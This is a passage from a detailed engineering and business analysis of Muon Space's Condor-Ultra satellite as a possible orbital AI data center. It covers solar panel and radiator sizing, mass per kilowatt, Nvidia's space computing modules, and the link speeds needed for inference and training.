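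Capacity is a poor guide to output. Muon describes the new plant as a tenfold expansion, which implies that it could already make about 50 satellites a year, but it has never launched more than seven in one year.

Suppose Muon did reach 500 Condor-Ultras a year. The table shows how much power they would supply to their payloads, and what a fleet would supply once eight years of production were in orbit, with each satellite lasting the eight years that Muon lists:

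| Version | Power per satellite | One year's output | Fleet after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, average power | 5 kW | 2.5 MW | 20 MW |
| First version, peak power | 20 kW | 10 MW | 80 MW |
| Largest planned version | 100 kW | 50 MW | 400 MW |

A full year of production would add a tenth of the power of a typical 100-megawatt AI data center at the satellites' peak power, or a fortieth at the average power that Muon lists. A year's production of the 100-kilowatt version would add half, if the satellites could supply that power continuously. Even after eight years, a fleet of 4,000 of the largest satellites would have less than half the power of one of the gigawatt sites that companies are now building.

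This output could still be valuable to a customer who specifically needs computing in orbit, but a single factory of this size could do little to relieve an electricity shortage on the ground.

### The money

Muon raised $250 million in August, bringing its total equity funding to more than $386 million. The round valued the company at $1.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE, citing Reuters. Dyer told Reuters that Muon was considering a stock market listing but was unlikely to list in 2027 unless its future revenue became clearer.

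Muon has to divide the new $250 million among several projects, including more production, new platforms, instruments, AI computing and faster data links. The money is enough to develop a satellite but far too little to build a fleet. Spread over 500 Condor-Ultras, it would come to $500,000 each, so customers would have to pay for nearly all of the production. Muon signed a little over $100 million of new contracts in 2024. It has won larger customers since then, but orders for hundreds of Condor-Ultras would be much larger still.

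Google, one of the investors, had already worked with Muon on FireSat (Google, *Three new satellites join the fight against wildfires*), so it had reasons to invest unrelated to data centers. In November it booked a Blue Origin rocket for Project Suncatcher, its own orbital computing project (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*).

### Who would supply a 100-kilowatt satellite?

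In the most specific published objection to Muon's plan, Patton (2026) argues that no supplier has a qualified cooling system or solar array for a 100-kilowatt satellite of this kind (*Parsing the Orbital Data Center Supply Chain*, The Journal of Space Commerce). A qualified part has passed tests for the conditions of its mission, such as vacuum, radiation and repeated heating and cooling. Companies that cool data centers on the ground have no qualified parts to sell.

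Patton also expects a shortage of triple-junction solar cells. These have three layers that each absorb different wavelengths of sunlight, which makes them efficient but expensive. Contractors for Golden Dome, the planned American missile defense system, could buy up much of the supply. Separately, Nvidia hasn't published how much radiation its space module can withstand.

The objection is weaker for the first satellite than for the later ones. Patton treats the 100-kilowatt version as confirmed and judges its parts against the 2028 deadline, but Muon has promised only 20 kilowatts by then. The nearest precedent for 100 kilowatts is the International Space Station, which has solar panels and radiators of roughly that capacity, so the physics is not in doubt. But the station weighs more than 400 tons, and its equipment is not a practical model for a satellite that has to be cheap and fold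 flat.

Muon Space plans to make the parts itself, saying in its June release that it is "internalizing all critical subsystems and components" for Condor-Ultra. This is a reasonable plan for cooling. Radiators consist of panels, pipes and perhaps pumps, which a capable satellite maker can design, and the San Jose plant has vacuum chambers and vibration tables for testing them. But Muon would have to run the same qualification tests as any supplier. In the release, it lists electronics, propulsion, communications, steering and software as work it has already brought in-house, but it doesn't list cooling.

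In-house production helps less with the chips, laser terminals and solar cells. Nvidia makes the computing module, and SpaceX makes the laser terminals. Muon hasn't announced any plan to manufacture solar cells, so it could still have to wait for them even if it assembles its own panels.

Ordinary silicon cells would be much easier to buy in bulk, but they degrade faster in orbit. Forethought assumes that silicon panels lose 8% of their output each year, which would leave about half after eight years. To supply 100 kilowatts at the end of its life, the satellite would need panels that could produce nearly 200 at the start.

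## How would the satellite make its power and shed its heat?

Condor-Ultra would get its electricity from solar panels and shed its heat through radiators. To run 20 kilowatts of AI chips around the clock, it would need about 113 square meters of solar panels and 50 square meters of radiators. Both are far too large to fit on the satellite's body, whose broad face measures about 21 square meters. A 100-kilowatt version would need five times as much, or 564 square meters of panels and 250 square meters of radiators.

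Muon hasn't published the area of the satellite's solar panels or radiators. These figures come from scaling down a design for one megawatt of computing by the NASA physicist Slava Turyshev. In *Orbital Data Centers: Spacecraft Constraints and Economic Viability*, Turyshev (2026) calculates that the full-size design would need 5,640 square meters of panels and 2,500 square meters of radiators. Both would fold up for launch and open in orbit, so their weight is a bigger problem than their size.

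### From sunlight to chips

Turyshev assumes that the panels turn 300 of the 1,361 watts of sunlight on each square meter into electricity, or 22%, after allowing for gaps between the cells, imperfect pointing and the efficiency that cells lose when they get warm. The panels also have to produce a good deal more than the chips consume. For 20 kilowatts of computing, Turyshev's assumptions work out like this:

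- Pumps, radios, the flight computer and voltage conversion add a quarter to the chips' 20 kilowatts, which makes 25.
- The wiring and electronics between the panels and the main supply lose 8%, so the panels have to deliver 27.2.
- The panels have full sun 95% of the time and must store energy for the rest, which raises the figure to 28.8.
- They lose 15% of their output by the end of the satellite's life, so they have to start at 33.8.
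- At 300 watts per square meter, 33.8 kilowatts takes 113 square meters.

SpaceX's planned computing satellite, AI1, offers a rough check. Quartz (2026) reports that its panels will produce 150 kilowatts at 250 watts per square meter, which implies a panel area of 600 square meters. That is 5 square meters for each kilowatt of average computing power, compared with 5.6 in Turyshev's design.

The type of solar cell could greatly change the panel area needed. Turyshev's 15% loss suits durable, expensive cells. Forethought instead expects companies to use cheap silicon, as SpaceX does on its Starlink internet satellites, and calculates that a Starlink-type panel yields about 196 watts per square meter when new. With that panel, an 8% loss each year and the eight-year life that Muon lists, a 20-kilowatt Condor-Ultra would need about 260 square meters, more than twice the earlier estimate. A shorter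 life would reduce the area, and Forethought plans for five years because it expects the chips to be out of date by then.

About 154 kilowatts of sunlight falls on 113 square meters of solar panels, and only 20 kilowatts reaches the chips as electricity. Most of the rest heats the panels. Because the panels are thin and have two large bare faces, they give off their own heat, and little of it has to pass through the satellite's radiators. The Intercept's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Talking About Putting Data Centers in Space?* treats the panels' heat as a further cooling problem, but it is a fairly mild one.

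### Why the electricity comes back as heat

Nearly all the electricity the satellite's equipment uses becomes heat, so if the equipment draws 25 kilowatts, the satellite has to shed close to 25 kilowatts of heat. Chips store almost none of the energy they use. Each time a transistor switches, a small current flows through a resistance and warms it. The laser beam that transmits the results also carries away some energy, but Turyshev treats that amount as negligible.

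A communications satellite can have somewhat smaller radiators than a data center satellite, because its antenna sends part of its power away as radio waves.

On the ground, a hot object loses most of its heat by convection, in which the air around it warms, rises and is replaced by cooler air. Fans speed this up, but orbit has no air. Conduction, the flow of heat through solid material, can move heat from one part of the satellite to another but can't get it off the satellite. "If you put a GPU in space and powered it, it would melt," the physicist Matthew Buckley of Rutgers University told The Intercept. That is true of a bare chip, so the satellite needs radiators.

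The heat passes from the chip into a metal plate with coolant running through it. A pump pushes the coolant through pipes to the radiator panels, where it releases its heat before returning. About half a kilogram of liquid ammonia would have to flow past the chips every second to carry 25 kilowatts while warming by ten degrees. TechSpot considers ammonia a more likely coolant than water for AI1. Water would freeze and could burst the pipes if the satellite shut down and went cold, whereas ammonia stays liquid down to −78°C.

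### The radiation law

Every warm surface gives off infrared light. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power it loses this way:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the power in watts and A is the radiating area in square meters. T is the surface temperature in kelvins, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273. The emissivity, ε, describes how well the surface radiates, from 0 for a perfect mirror to 1 for an ideal black surface. Good radiator coatings reach about 0.9. The physical constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.

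The heat a radiator gives off rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a modest rise in temperature greatly reduces the area it needs. In Turyshev's example, making a radiator 10% hotter, from 350 to 385 kelvins, cuts its area by nearly a third.

A radiator in orbit also absorbs heat. Sunlight can strike it directly or after bouncing off the Earth, the Earth itself glows in the infrared, and other parts of the satellite block some of its view of deep space. Turyshev allows for all this with two more terms:

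P = A(εησT⁴ − q)

Here η is the share of the radiator's surroundings that it can usefully radiate to, which Turyshev sets at 0.85. The heat the radiator absorbs, q, is 150 watts per square meter. At 350 kelvins, or 77°C, each square meter emits 651 watts and absorbs 150, so it sheds a net 501 watts. Dividing 25,000 watts by 501 gives the 50 square meters for a 20-kilowatt Condor-Ultra.

The absorbed heat makes temperature matter even more, because it stays the same while the emission falls. The table applies Turyshev's formula at lower temperatures:

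| Radiator temperature | Area for 20 kW of chips | Area for 100 kW of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 77°C (Turyshev's base case) | 50 m² | 250 m² |
| 60°C | 65 m² | 325 m² |
| 40°C | 94 m² | 468 m² |
| 20°C | 147 m² | 734 m² |

Turyshev's 77°C is probably too hot. Heat flows only from warmer to cooler things, so the chip must be hotter than the plate, the plate hotter than the coolant, and the coolant hotter than the radiator. According to Forethought, modern AI chips slow themselves down at around 83 to 85°C, and the practical limit for the coolant is 40 to 60°C. Turyshev acknowledges that 77°C leaves little margin. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), an engineering study of how to run much larger stations, adds that hotter chips leak more current and wear out sooner.

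A heat pump, which works like a refrigerator, could make the radiator hotter than the chips. Forethought decided this wasn't worth the trouble. By Forethought's figures, raising the radiator from 40°C to 80°C would cut the area needed for a given amount of heat by about 40%. But a pump half as efficient as the theoretical best would use about a quarter as much power as the heat it moved. The radiator would have to shed that energy too, so it would shrink by only 27%, and the solar panels, already the larger structure, would have to grow by about a quarter.

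### One face or two?

Turyshev's assumption about temperature makes the estimated radiator too small, but the way he calculates area may make it too large. The formula gives the area of the surface that radiates. A flat panel has two faces, so if both have a clear view of space, 50 square meters of radiating surface takes only 25 square meters of panel. Turyshev doesn't specify whether his 2,500 square meters is surface area or panel area.

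Forethought counts both faces. It assumes white paint that absorbs only 9% of sunlight, and finds that each square meter of panel gets rid of 633 watts at 20°C and 866 at 40°C. SpaceX has published a total for AI1, which will have 110 square meters of liquid-cooled radiators for an average of 120 kilowatts of computing, according to Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space*. Scaling each of these to Condor-Ultra, with the same 25% of extra power in the Forethought rows, gives a range:

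| Basis | Radiators for 20 kW | Radiators for 100 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Turyshev, 77°C | 50 m² | 250 m² |
| Forethought, 20°C | 39 m² | 197 m² |
| Forethought, 40°C | 29 m² | 144 m² |
| SpaceX's AI1, average load | 18 m² | 92 m² |

Forethought's formula mistakenly multiplies the Earth's infrared radiation by the paint's 9% absorption, which applies to sunlight. The right factor is about 92%, because a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. Correcting this lowers the estimate of heat shed by about 48 watts per square meter, or 8% at 20°C. But Forethought also assumes that full sunlight falls on one face, which lowers its estimate by 123 watts per square meter, and a panel that stayed edge-on to the Sun would avoid nearly all of that. So the estimate is still reasonable, and may be a little low.

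Keeping the panel edge-on is easiest in a dawn-dusk orbit, because the Sun always shines from the side of the orbit. But a panel that is edge-on to both the Sun and the Earth has to fly face-first, which exposes it to the most drag from the thin upper air and the most debris.

AI1's radiators are small for their load, so they must run hot. By Forethought's formula, 110 square meters of two-sided panel would have to be at nearly 60°C, the top of Forethought's practical range, to shed 120 kilowatts, and at around 75°C to shed the satellite's peak of 150 kilowatts. Any heat from the rest of the satellite would raise both temperatures. SpaceX may plan for short peaks, or for chips that tolerate more heat.

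A fair estimate for a 20-kilowatt Condor-Ultra, then, is 20 to 65 square meters of radiator. Even the low end would cover about one whole broad face of the body, and Muon has promised most of one face to the customer's antennas and sensors, so a computing version would almost certainly need radiators that unfold. Rebekah Reed, a former NASA official, says in an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026) that large radiators and large solar panels together mean very large satellites, or a great many smaller ones.

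The version Muon has specified is easier to cool. Its payload can draw 20 kilowatts at peak but only 5 on average. In Turyshev's model, that average requires about 28 square meters of solar panels and 12 or 13 of radiators. The satellite's own metal could absorb much of the heat from each burst. If all 1,500 kilograms of the platform were aluminum and warmed evenly, a 24-minute burst at full power would raise its temperature by only about 16 degrees, and the radiators could shed the stored heat while the payload was off. In practice the heat would not spread so evenly. Still, radiators on the satellite's body might be enough for radar or communications, but not for a data center that runs continuously.

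### Outside the dawn-dusk orbit

All these areas assume near-constant sunlight, but Muon also offers Condor-Ultra for orbits that pass through the Earth's shadow on every lap. The time in shadow depends on the height of the orbit and on the beta angle, β, between the orbit and the direction of the Sun:

share of each lap in shadow = φ ÷ 180°, where cos φ = √(1 − (R/r)²) ÷ cos β

R is the Earth's radius and r is the distance from the Earth's center to the satellite. At a height of 550 kilometers, with the Sun in the plane of the orbit (β = 0), φ is 67 degrees and the satellite is in shadow for 37% of each orbit, or 35.6 minutes. When β is larger than 67 degrees, the satellite is never in shadow, and a dawn-dusk orbit keeps β above 67 degrees for most of the year. A higher orbit barely shortens the time in shadow, since Turyshev still finds up to 34.8 minutes at 1,200 kilometers, just above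 the top of Muon's range.

To keep 20 kilowatts of chips running through 35 minutes of darkness, the satellite would need 14.6 kilowatt-hours from its battery, about as much as a household battery stores. The study of megawatt-class stations assumes 75 to 150 usable watt-hours per kilogram at the end of the battery's life, so this battery would weigh 97 to 194 kilograms. At 100 kilowatts, it would weigh about 490 to 970 kilograms.

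Those figures per kilogram are low because the battery has to survive many cycles of charging and discharging. A satellite at 550 kilometers orbits Earth about 15 times a day, so its battery could go through 44,000 cycles over eight years. Batteries last longer when they never run close to empty, and Turyshev limits each discharge to 30 to 80% of capacity.

The solar panels would have to be larger too, because they would need to run the chips and recharge the battery in about 60 minutes of sunlight. In Turyshev's model, this takes 57% more panel area, or 177 square meters for 20 kilowatts and 884 for 100. The operator could avoid the extra weight by switching the chips off in the dark, but expensive chips would then be idle more than a third of the time. The dawn-dusk orbit is therefore the better choice for a data center, though a communications company might accept the batteries to reach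 its customers at the right times of day.

### Does heat rule it out?

The experts whom The Intercept interviewed made a narrower claim than the common one that heat makes orbital data centers impossible. Buckley said that anyone with enough money could keep chips cool in space, but called the idea stupid because a building on the ground does the same job for much less. Ali Hajimiri, an electrical engineer at Caltech who once worked on a similar project, objected that heat pipes and other cooling parts are heavy. Philip Johnston of Starcloud replied that the company's plans need no new physics. The two sides agree on that point, and their dispute is over how much the radiators would weigh.

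The International Space Station has the heaviest radiators in this comparison, shedding about 13 watts per kilogram by Forethought's estimate. At that rate, a Condor-Ultra with 20 kilowatts of chips would need 1,900 kilograms of radiators, more than the 1,500-kilogram platform they would cool. The critics would be right about this satellite if nobody could build lighter radiators.

Forethought thinks engineers could build radiators that shed 13 to 28 times as much heat per kilogram. Its cautious design is a carbon-fiber panel 1.5 millimeters thick that weighs 2.4 kilograms per square meter, or 3.6 with pipes, pumps and coolant. At 20°C, it would shed about 175 watts per kilogram. A thinner honeycomb panel at 40°C would shed about 360. The radiators for 20 kilowatts of chips would then weigh about 70 to 140 kilograms.

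Part of this gain is plausible because it comes from running the panels warmer. Forethought says the Station cools its ammonia to about −40°C, and a panel at 20 to 40°C emits 2.5 to 3.3 times as much heat per square meter as one at −40°C.

The rest of the gain comes from thinner, lighter panels, for which the evidence is weaker. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center has built and ground-tested carbon-composite radiators. Forethought infers from those tests about 90 watts per kilogram for a complete system, which is seven times better than the Station but only half of Forethought's cautious figure. Turyshev's base case is close to that estimate, at 100 watts per kilogram, because it assumes 5 kilograms per square meter.

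Turyshev has good reason to include the extra weight, because a grain of debris can puncture a coolant pipe. The expected number of punctures rises in proportion to the radiator's area and its time in orbit. A large radiator therefore needs separate sections with valves between them, so that a single hole doesn't drain the whole system. Forethought's 50% allowance covers the plumbing, but Forethought doesn't mention valves or spare loops. Using Turyshev's figure, the radiators for 20 kilowatts of chips would weigh 250 kilograms, which is a significant burden on a 1,500-kilogram platform but not a prohibitive one.

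Very little of this hardware has flown. The Space Station is still the largest power producer in orbit, according to WYSU (2026), and its radiators are the only ones in this comparison that have worked in space. SpaceX plans to fly its first AI1 prototypes in early 2027. Forethought acknowledges that nobody has deployed radiators as light as it proposes at the scale a data center would need. The 20-kilowatt satellite looks achievable even with fairly heavy radiators. A 100-kilowatt satellite would need roughly as much cooling as the Station has, but would weigh only about a hundredth as much.

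SpaceX says its satellites will cut the power used for cooling by a factor of ten because they need no chillers or fans. That may be true, but the best data centers on the ground use only 7 to 10% of their electricity for cooling, according to Forethought, so the savings would be small.

### How many kilograms per kilowatt?

Engineers compare designs like these by dividing the satellite's mass by the power it supplies. A lower figure means less to launch. Condor-Ultra comes to 75 kilograms per kilowatt, Turyshev's model gives 34 to 59, and SpaceX claims the equivalent of about 14 for AI1. Taken at face value, Condor-Ultra is five times as heavy for its power as its best-known rival. But each figure measures something different:

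| Design | Kilograms per kilowatt | Mass counted | Power counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condor-Ultra | 75 | Platform only | 20 kW peak |
| Condor-Ultra | 370 | Platform and payload | 5 kW average |
| Turyshev, 1 MW satellite | 34–59 | Whole satellite | Continuous, at end of life |
| Turyshev, cluster of 100 kW satellites | 49 | Satellites and shared relay craft | Continuous, at end of life |
| SpaceX's AI1 | 14 | Not stated | Not stated |

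The figure of 75 makes Condor-Ultra look better than it should, because it leaves out the payload and uses peak power. Including the payload and using average power gives 370, but that is too harsh, because Muon's average has to hold in orbits with long periods in Earth's shadow, and much of the platform's weight probably goes into supporting a large antenna. Muon also doesn't say whether its power figures are for new or old solar panels. Some manufacturers do, such as Blue Canyon Technologies, which lists one satellite's average payload power at the end of its life.

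Turyshev's range is the most carefully defined. Solar panels account for 16.9 kilograms per kilowatt and radiators for 12.5. Everything else, including the body, thrusters, shielding and chip packaging, adds 5 to 30. The model includes no battery, so it applies only in near-constant sunlight. It also depends heavily on how much power the solar panels produce for their weight. Turyshev expects 100 watts per kilogram, while the figure for existing spacecraft ranges from 30 to 165.

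Based on the model, weight probably doesn't limit Condor-Ultra to an average of 5 kilowatts. Panels and radiators for 20 continuous kilowatts would weigh about 590 kilograms in a dawn-dusk orbit. In an orbit with long periods in Earth's shadow, larger panels and a battery would raise the total to between 880 and 970 kilograms. Either design would leave at least 500 of the platform's 1,500 kilograms for everything else. Muon may have decided that its first customers didn't want to pay for such large solar panels.

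SpaceX's figure, 70 kilowatts per ton, is the hardest to interpret. AI1 would weigh 2.1 tons if the figure is for peak power, or 1.7 tons if it is for average power. By Forethought's figures, the solar panels on the Starlink V3 satellite weigh about 2.2 kilograms per square meter. Six hundred square meters of them would weigh 1.3 tons, and 110 square meters of Forethought's lightweight radiators would add 0.3 to 0.4 tons. Even at 2.1 tons, that leaves only about half a ton for the chips, body, thrusters and laser terminals. Either SpaceX has a much lighter solar panel in mind, or its figure leaves out some of the equipment.

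*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a design with a lower mass per kilowatt, about 9 kilograms. The satellite, at about 150 tons, would combine solar cells, chips and radiators in thousands of identical panels, each supplying one kilowatt. Heat would travel only a short distance before leaving, so the satellite would need no long coolant pipes. Muon couldn't easily use this design for Condor-Ultra because it wants one platform that can carry an antenna for one customer and chips for another.

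The most useful comparison for the largest Condor-Ultra is Turyshev's satellite, which has the same power, 100 kilowatts. It would weigh between 3.6 and 6.9 tons, depending mostly on the mass of the body and the chip packaging. Multiplying the mass of Muon's present platform by five gave 7.5 tons, so the largest Condor-Ultra should weigh less than that if Muon can match even the heavy end of Turyshev's range.

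## What AI work could one satellite do?

With 20 kilowatts of continuous power, a Condor-Ultra could run about ten of Nvidia's newest AI chips. Ten chips have enough memory for a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up an AI model), and the planned data link is easily fast enough to carry questions up and answers down. But several satellites could not train a large model together in the usual way, because the links between them would be hundreds of times too slow.

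### Nvidia's Space-1 module

Nvidia (2026) announced the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, designed for satellites like this, on 16 March. It pairs a Vera CPU, a general-purpose processor that runs the software and assigns tasks, with a Rubin GPU, which does the AI calculations. Nvidia's product page, *Space Computing*, lists Muon Space as a partner.

Nvidia's advertised "up to 25x more AI compute" is a comparison between two chips, not a measure of the whole module. The launch text in GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches space computing* compares the module's Rubin GPU with a single H100, the older Nvidia chip that Starcloud-1 carried into orbit.

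The factor of 25 probably comes from comparing different kinds of arithmetic. A Rubin GPU can do about 50 million billion calculations per second (50 petaflops) with 4-bit numbers, which are very coarse but good enough for running many trained models. An H100 has no fast 4-bit mode and reaches about 2 petaflops with 8-bit numbers. That ratio is 25, so part of the gain comes from using 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones.

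Many users would see a smaller improvement, because a chip has to read a large part of the model from its memory to write each word of an answer, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. A Rubin GPU in a ground data center reads about 22 terabytes per second, less than seven times the H100's rate of about 3.35.

Nvidia's product page has no figures for the module's power, mass or radiation tolerance, so a satellite designer can't yet tell from public information how many would fit. The release date is also vague. In March, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Vera Rubin Space Module* (2026) quoted Nvidia as promising it "at a later date", while Mobility Engineering Technology's *NVIDIA’s Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit* (2026) said it was expected before the end of the year.

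### Kyber Galaxy

On 1 December 2026, Nvidia unveiled Kyber Galaxy, a much larger system it is designing with SpaceX. It adapts the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack for ground data centers in which 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs work as one computer. SpaceX will use Kyber Galaxy in Starmind, its planned fleet of computing satellites, and the companies want the first launch in 2027.

Kyber Galaxy has the same number of chips as the rack on the ground. According to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026), the chips sit on 18 computing blades, which works out to four GPUs and two CPUs per blade. Nine more blades hold the switches that pass data between the GPUs. All the blades plug into a central board, so this traffic needs no internal cables. Nvidia is aiming for a third of the ground rack's mass and volume.

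TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, put the mass at about half a metric ton. TechSpot couldn't tell whether this includes radiators and solar panels. It almost certainly doesn't, because the solar panels of SpaceX's first Starmind satellite, AI1, would weigh more than a ton on their own, and GeekRadar says the one-third target applies only to the computing package.

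Nvidia hasn't disclosed how much power Kyber Galaxy uses, but SpaceX's plans for its AI1 satellite allow an estimate. Nvidia (2026) promises up to 3.6 exaflops per satellite, which is 72 times the 50 petaflops of one Rubin GPU, so each satellite should carry one Kyber Galaxy. AI1 is supposed to supply its computers with 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak.

| | Kyber Galaxy | First Condor-Ultra | Largest planned variant |
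|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | About 500 kg | Carries 350 to 400 kg | Not published |
| Power | Probably 120 to 150 kW | Supplies 20 kW at peak, 5 kW on average | Supplies 100 kW |

The first Condor-Ultra could not carry Kyber Galaxy, which would be at least 100 kilograms too heavy and need six times the available power. The 100-kilowatt variant could run the system if Muon raised the payload limit and the operator slowed the chips down or switched some of them off.

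It isn't clear that Muon could buy one. Nvidia says the work with SpaceX will produce a reference architecture, a standard design that other space companies can build on, but it has named no other customer. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) describes its use on other AI spacecraft only as a possibility.

A smaller system would suit Muon better. In the same technical post, Nvidia mentions bringing the performance of the Vera Rubin NVL4 to orbit. The number in these names is how many GPUs are linked, so an NVL4 has four. Two NVL4s would use most of the 20 kilowatts.

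### How many chips can it power?

The estimate that 20 kilowatts can power ten GPUs uses a rule of thumb of 2 kilowatts per GPU. Eric Benoist, an analyst at the French bank Natixis, explains the figure in Natixis CIB's *Moonshot?*. A GB300-class GPU draws about 1.4 kilowatts, and networking, storage and cooling bring the total to at least 2.

GB300 is the generation before Rubin, so the rule needs checking. If AI1 gives all its computing power to 72 Rubin GPUs, each one gets 1.67 kilowatts on average and 2.08 at peak, including its share of everything else in the package. That supports the 2-kilowatt figure. But SpaceX may be running the chips more slowly than a ground data center would, to save on panels and radiators. Nvidia's chips have also become hungrier with each generation, from 0.7 kilowatts for an H100 to 1.4 for a GB300, and a Rubin at full speed could easily need more than 2 with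 its overhead. The table tests a range:

| Power per GPU, with overhead | GPUs on 5 kW | GPUs on 20 kW | GPUs on 100 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 kW (AI1's average) | 3 | 12 | 60 |
| 2 kW (rule of thumb) | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 kW (pessimistic) | 1 | 6 | 33 |

A reasonable estimate is ten for a satellite that can supply 20 kilowatts continuously, and two or three for Muon's present design, which averages 5 kilowatts.

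Weight is less of a problem than power. Kyber Galaxy's half ton works out to 7 kilograms per GPU, including the CPUs, switches and casing, so ten GPUs would weigh about 70 kilograms. Even if the customer's 350 kilograms also had to cover the heaviest radiators considered earlier, at 250 kilograms, the total of about 320 kilograms would fit.

### Which models would fit?

A model has to fit in the chips' memory before it can answer anything. The weights take up this much space:

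gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Each Rubin GPU in a ground data center has 288 gigabytes of memory, so ten have 2,880. If the space version has the same amount, ten GPUs could hold any model in this table, with the weights stored as 4-bit numbers:

| Model | Parameters | Weights | GPUs needed for the weights | Upload at 25 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba | 235 billion | 118 GB | 1 | 38 seconds |
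| Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 2 | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| A hypothetical larger model | 5 trillion | 2,500 GB | 9 | 13 minutes 20 seconds |

Qwen3 and Kimi K2 are 2025 models that anyone can download. Newer open models of similar size would also fit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models, so outsiders can't check whether those would fit. The companies would also have to agree to put them on someone else's satellite.

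Besides the weights, a chip answering a question has to store data about the conversation so far, so that it doesn't reprocess everything for each new token (a word or piece of a word, about four characters on average). For a model built like Kimi K2, this data takes very roughly 70 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, which an AI agent might reach while working through a large set of documents, would need about 7 gigabytes.

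With Kimi K2 loaded, ten GPUs would have room for about 340 of these long conversations at once, or tens of thousands of short ones. Muon's average power supports two GPUs, which would have room for only ten of the long ones. So even the satellite Muon has specified could hold a large model, but it would serve few customers with it.

### Getting questions up and answers down

Condor-Ultra would reach the internet through a Starlink Mini Laser, a SpaceX terminal that aims a beam of light at a passing Starlink satellite. Starlink would relay the data to the ground, so Condor-Ultra could stay connected almost anywhere in its orbit without waiting to pass over a ground station. Muon expects 25 gigabits per second from this link and plans to test a terminal in orbit for the first time in 2027.

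Text needs very little of that capacity. If the satellite produced a million tokens per second, which would be a very high rate for ten GPUs, the answers would use about 32 megabits per second, or little more than a thousandth of the link's capacity. Longer questions and attached documents would add to this, but the link has plenty of capacity left for them.

Distance also matters little for text. Forethought estimates the delay between low orbit and the ground at a few milliseconds. Even with relaying, the total delay is small compared with the several seconds a chatbot often takes to finish an answer.

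Loading a new model isn't much of a burden either. A trillion-parameter model would take less than three minutes to upload at the full 25 gigabits per second, and the operator might change models a few times a year. Without Starlink, a 1-gigabit-per-second radio link would need 67 minutes of contact, or about 11 six-minute passes over a ground station.

The satellite could therefore do useful inference on its own. Its links become a serious limit only when a job requires chips on different satellites to work together.

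### Why training needs faster links

Each Rubin GPU in an AI rack can exchange 3.6 terabytes (28,800 gigabits) per second with the others, according to Mobility Engineering Technology. Nvidia usually counts both directions together, so the rate each way is about 14,400 gigabits per second. Condor-Ultra's laser links to neighboring satellites would carry 100 gigabits per second, shared among all the chips on board.

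Suppose 100 Condor-Ultras, each with ten GPUs, train a model with 100 billion parameters. Each satellite holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the text.

1. In each step, the satellites together read 4 million tokens. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, or 2.4 × 10¹⁸ in all. If each GPU manages 5 petaflops in practice, the thousand GPUs finish in about half a second.
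2. Each satellite now has a list of proposed changes to the model, one for each parameter. At two bytes each, the list takes up 200 gigabytes.
3. The satellites have to average their lists before anyone can start the next step. In the standard method, each satellite sends and receives about twice the length of the list, which is 400 gigabytes or 3,200 gigabits.

The time this exchange takes depends on the link:

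| Link | Gigabits per second, each way | Time for one exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Condor-Ultra through Starlink | 25 | 128 seconds |
| Condor-Ultra to another satellite | 100 | 32 seconds |
| Google's laboratory test | 800 | 4 seconds |
| Google's target for its satellites | 10,000 | 0.3 seconds |
| One Rubin GPU inside a rack | 14,400 | 0.2 seconds |

With Muon's 100-gigabit links, the chips would calculate for half a second in each training step and then wait 32 seconds. They would be busy 1.5% of the time. Training a full-size model takes many steps, so doing it this way would be impractical.

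Exchanging results less often might get around this. Researchers have trained smaller models on widely separated computers that work alone for hundreds of steps before comparing results. If the satellites exchanged their lists once every 500 steps, they would calculate for four minutes and then wait for 32 seconds, so the chips would be in use 88% of the time. However, the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make the finished model worse, and it is uncertain how well the method works for the largest models with many participants. A thousand GPUs is also a small number by current standards, since Meta was already training on 16,384 H100s in 2024.

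One satellite could also train a model by itself. Training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips have to store each weight along with its proposed change and other records. Ten GPUs could therefore hold a model of up to 180 billion parameters during training. They would take far too long to train one that size from scratch, but they could adapt a trained model to a new camera or type of image.

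### Google's answer: fly closer together

Google's proposed cluster of 81 satellites would make the links faster by keeping neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. A laser beam spreads out as it travels, so moving two satellites from 2,000 kilometers apart to 200 meters would in principle make the signal 100 million times stronger. In practice, the gain stops once the receiver catches nearly the whole beam. The stronger signal would let Google use the same kind of equipment that sends data through optical fibers on the ground. This equipment needs a lot of light at the receiving end, but it transmits many colors at once, each carrying its own stream of data.

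At Google's target of 10,000 gigabits per second, the exchange in the example would take about a third of a second. The satellites would spend more time calculating than waiting, so the target is roughly what ordinary training needs. Forethought thinks 1,000 to 2,000 gigabits per second might be possible for each pair of transceivers. At those speeds, the satellites would wait 1.6 to 3.2 seconds per step, unless each carried several pairs.

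The difficulty would then be keeping the satellites in place and their beams on target while small differences in gravity and air drag pushed them apart. Large solar panels make this harder. SpaceX's AI1 measures 70 meters from wingtip to wingtip, and a 100-kilowatt Condor-Ultra would need almost as much panel area. Satellites 100 meters apart would therefore have little room for error and could shade each other.

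Muon hasn't announced a tight cluster of Condor-Ultras, although it has three satellites that fly in formation for Sierra Nevada Corporation. Given the data links Muon has described publicly, each Condor-Ultra is best treated as a separate small computer.

### What radiation does to a chip

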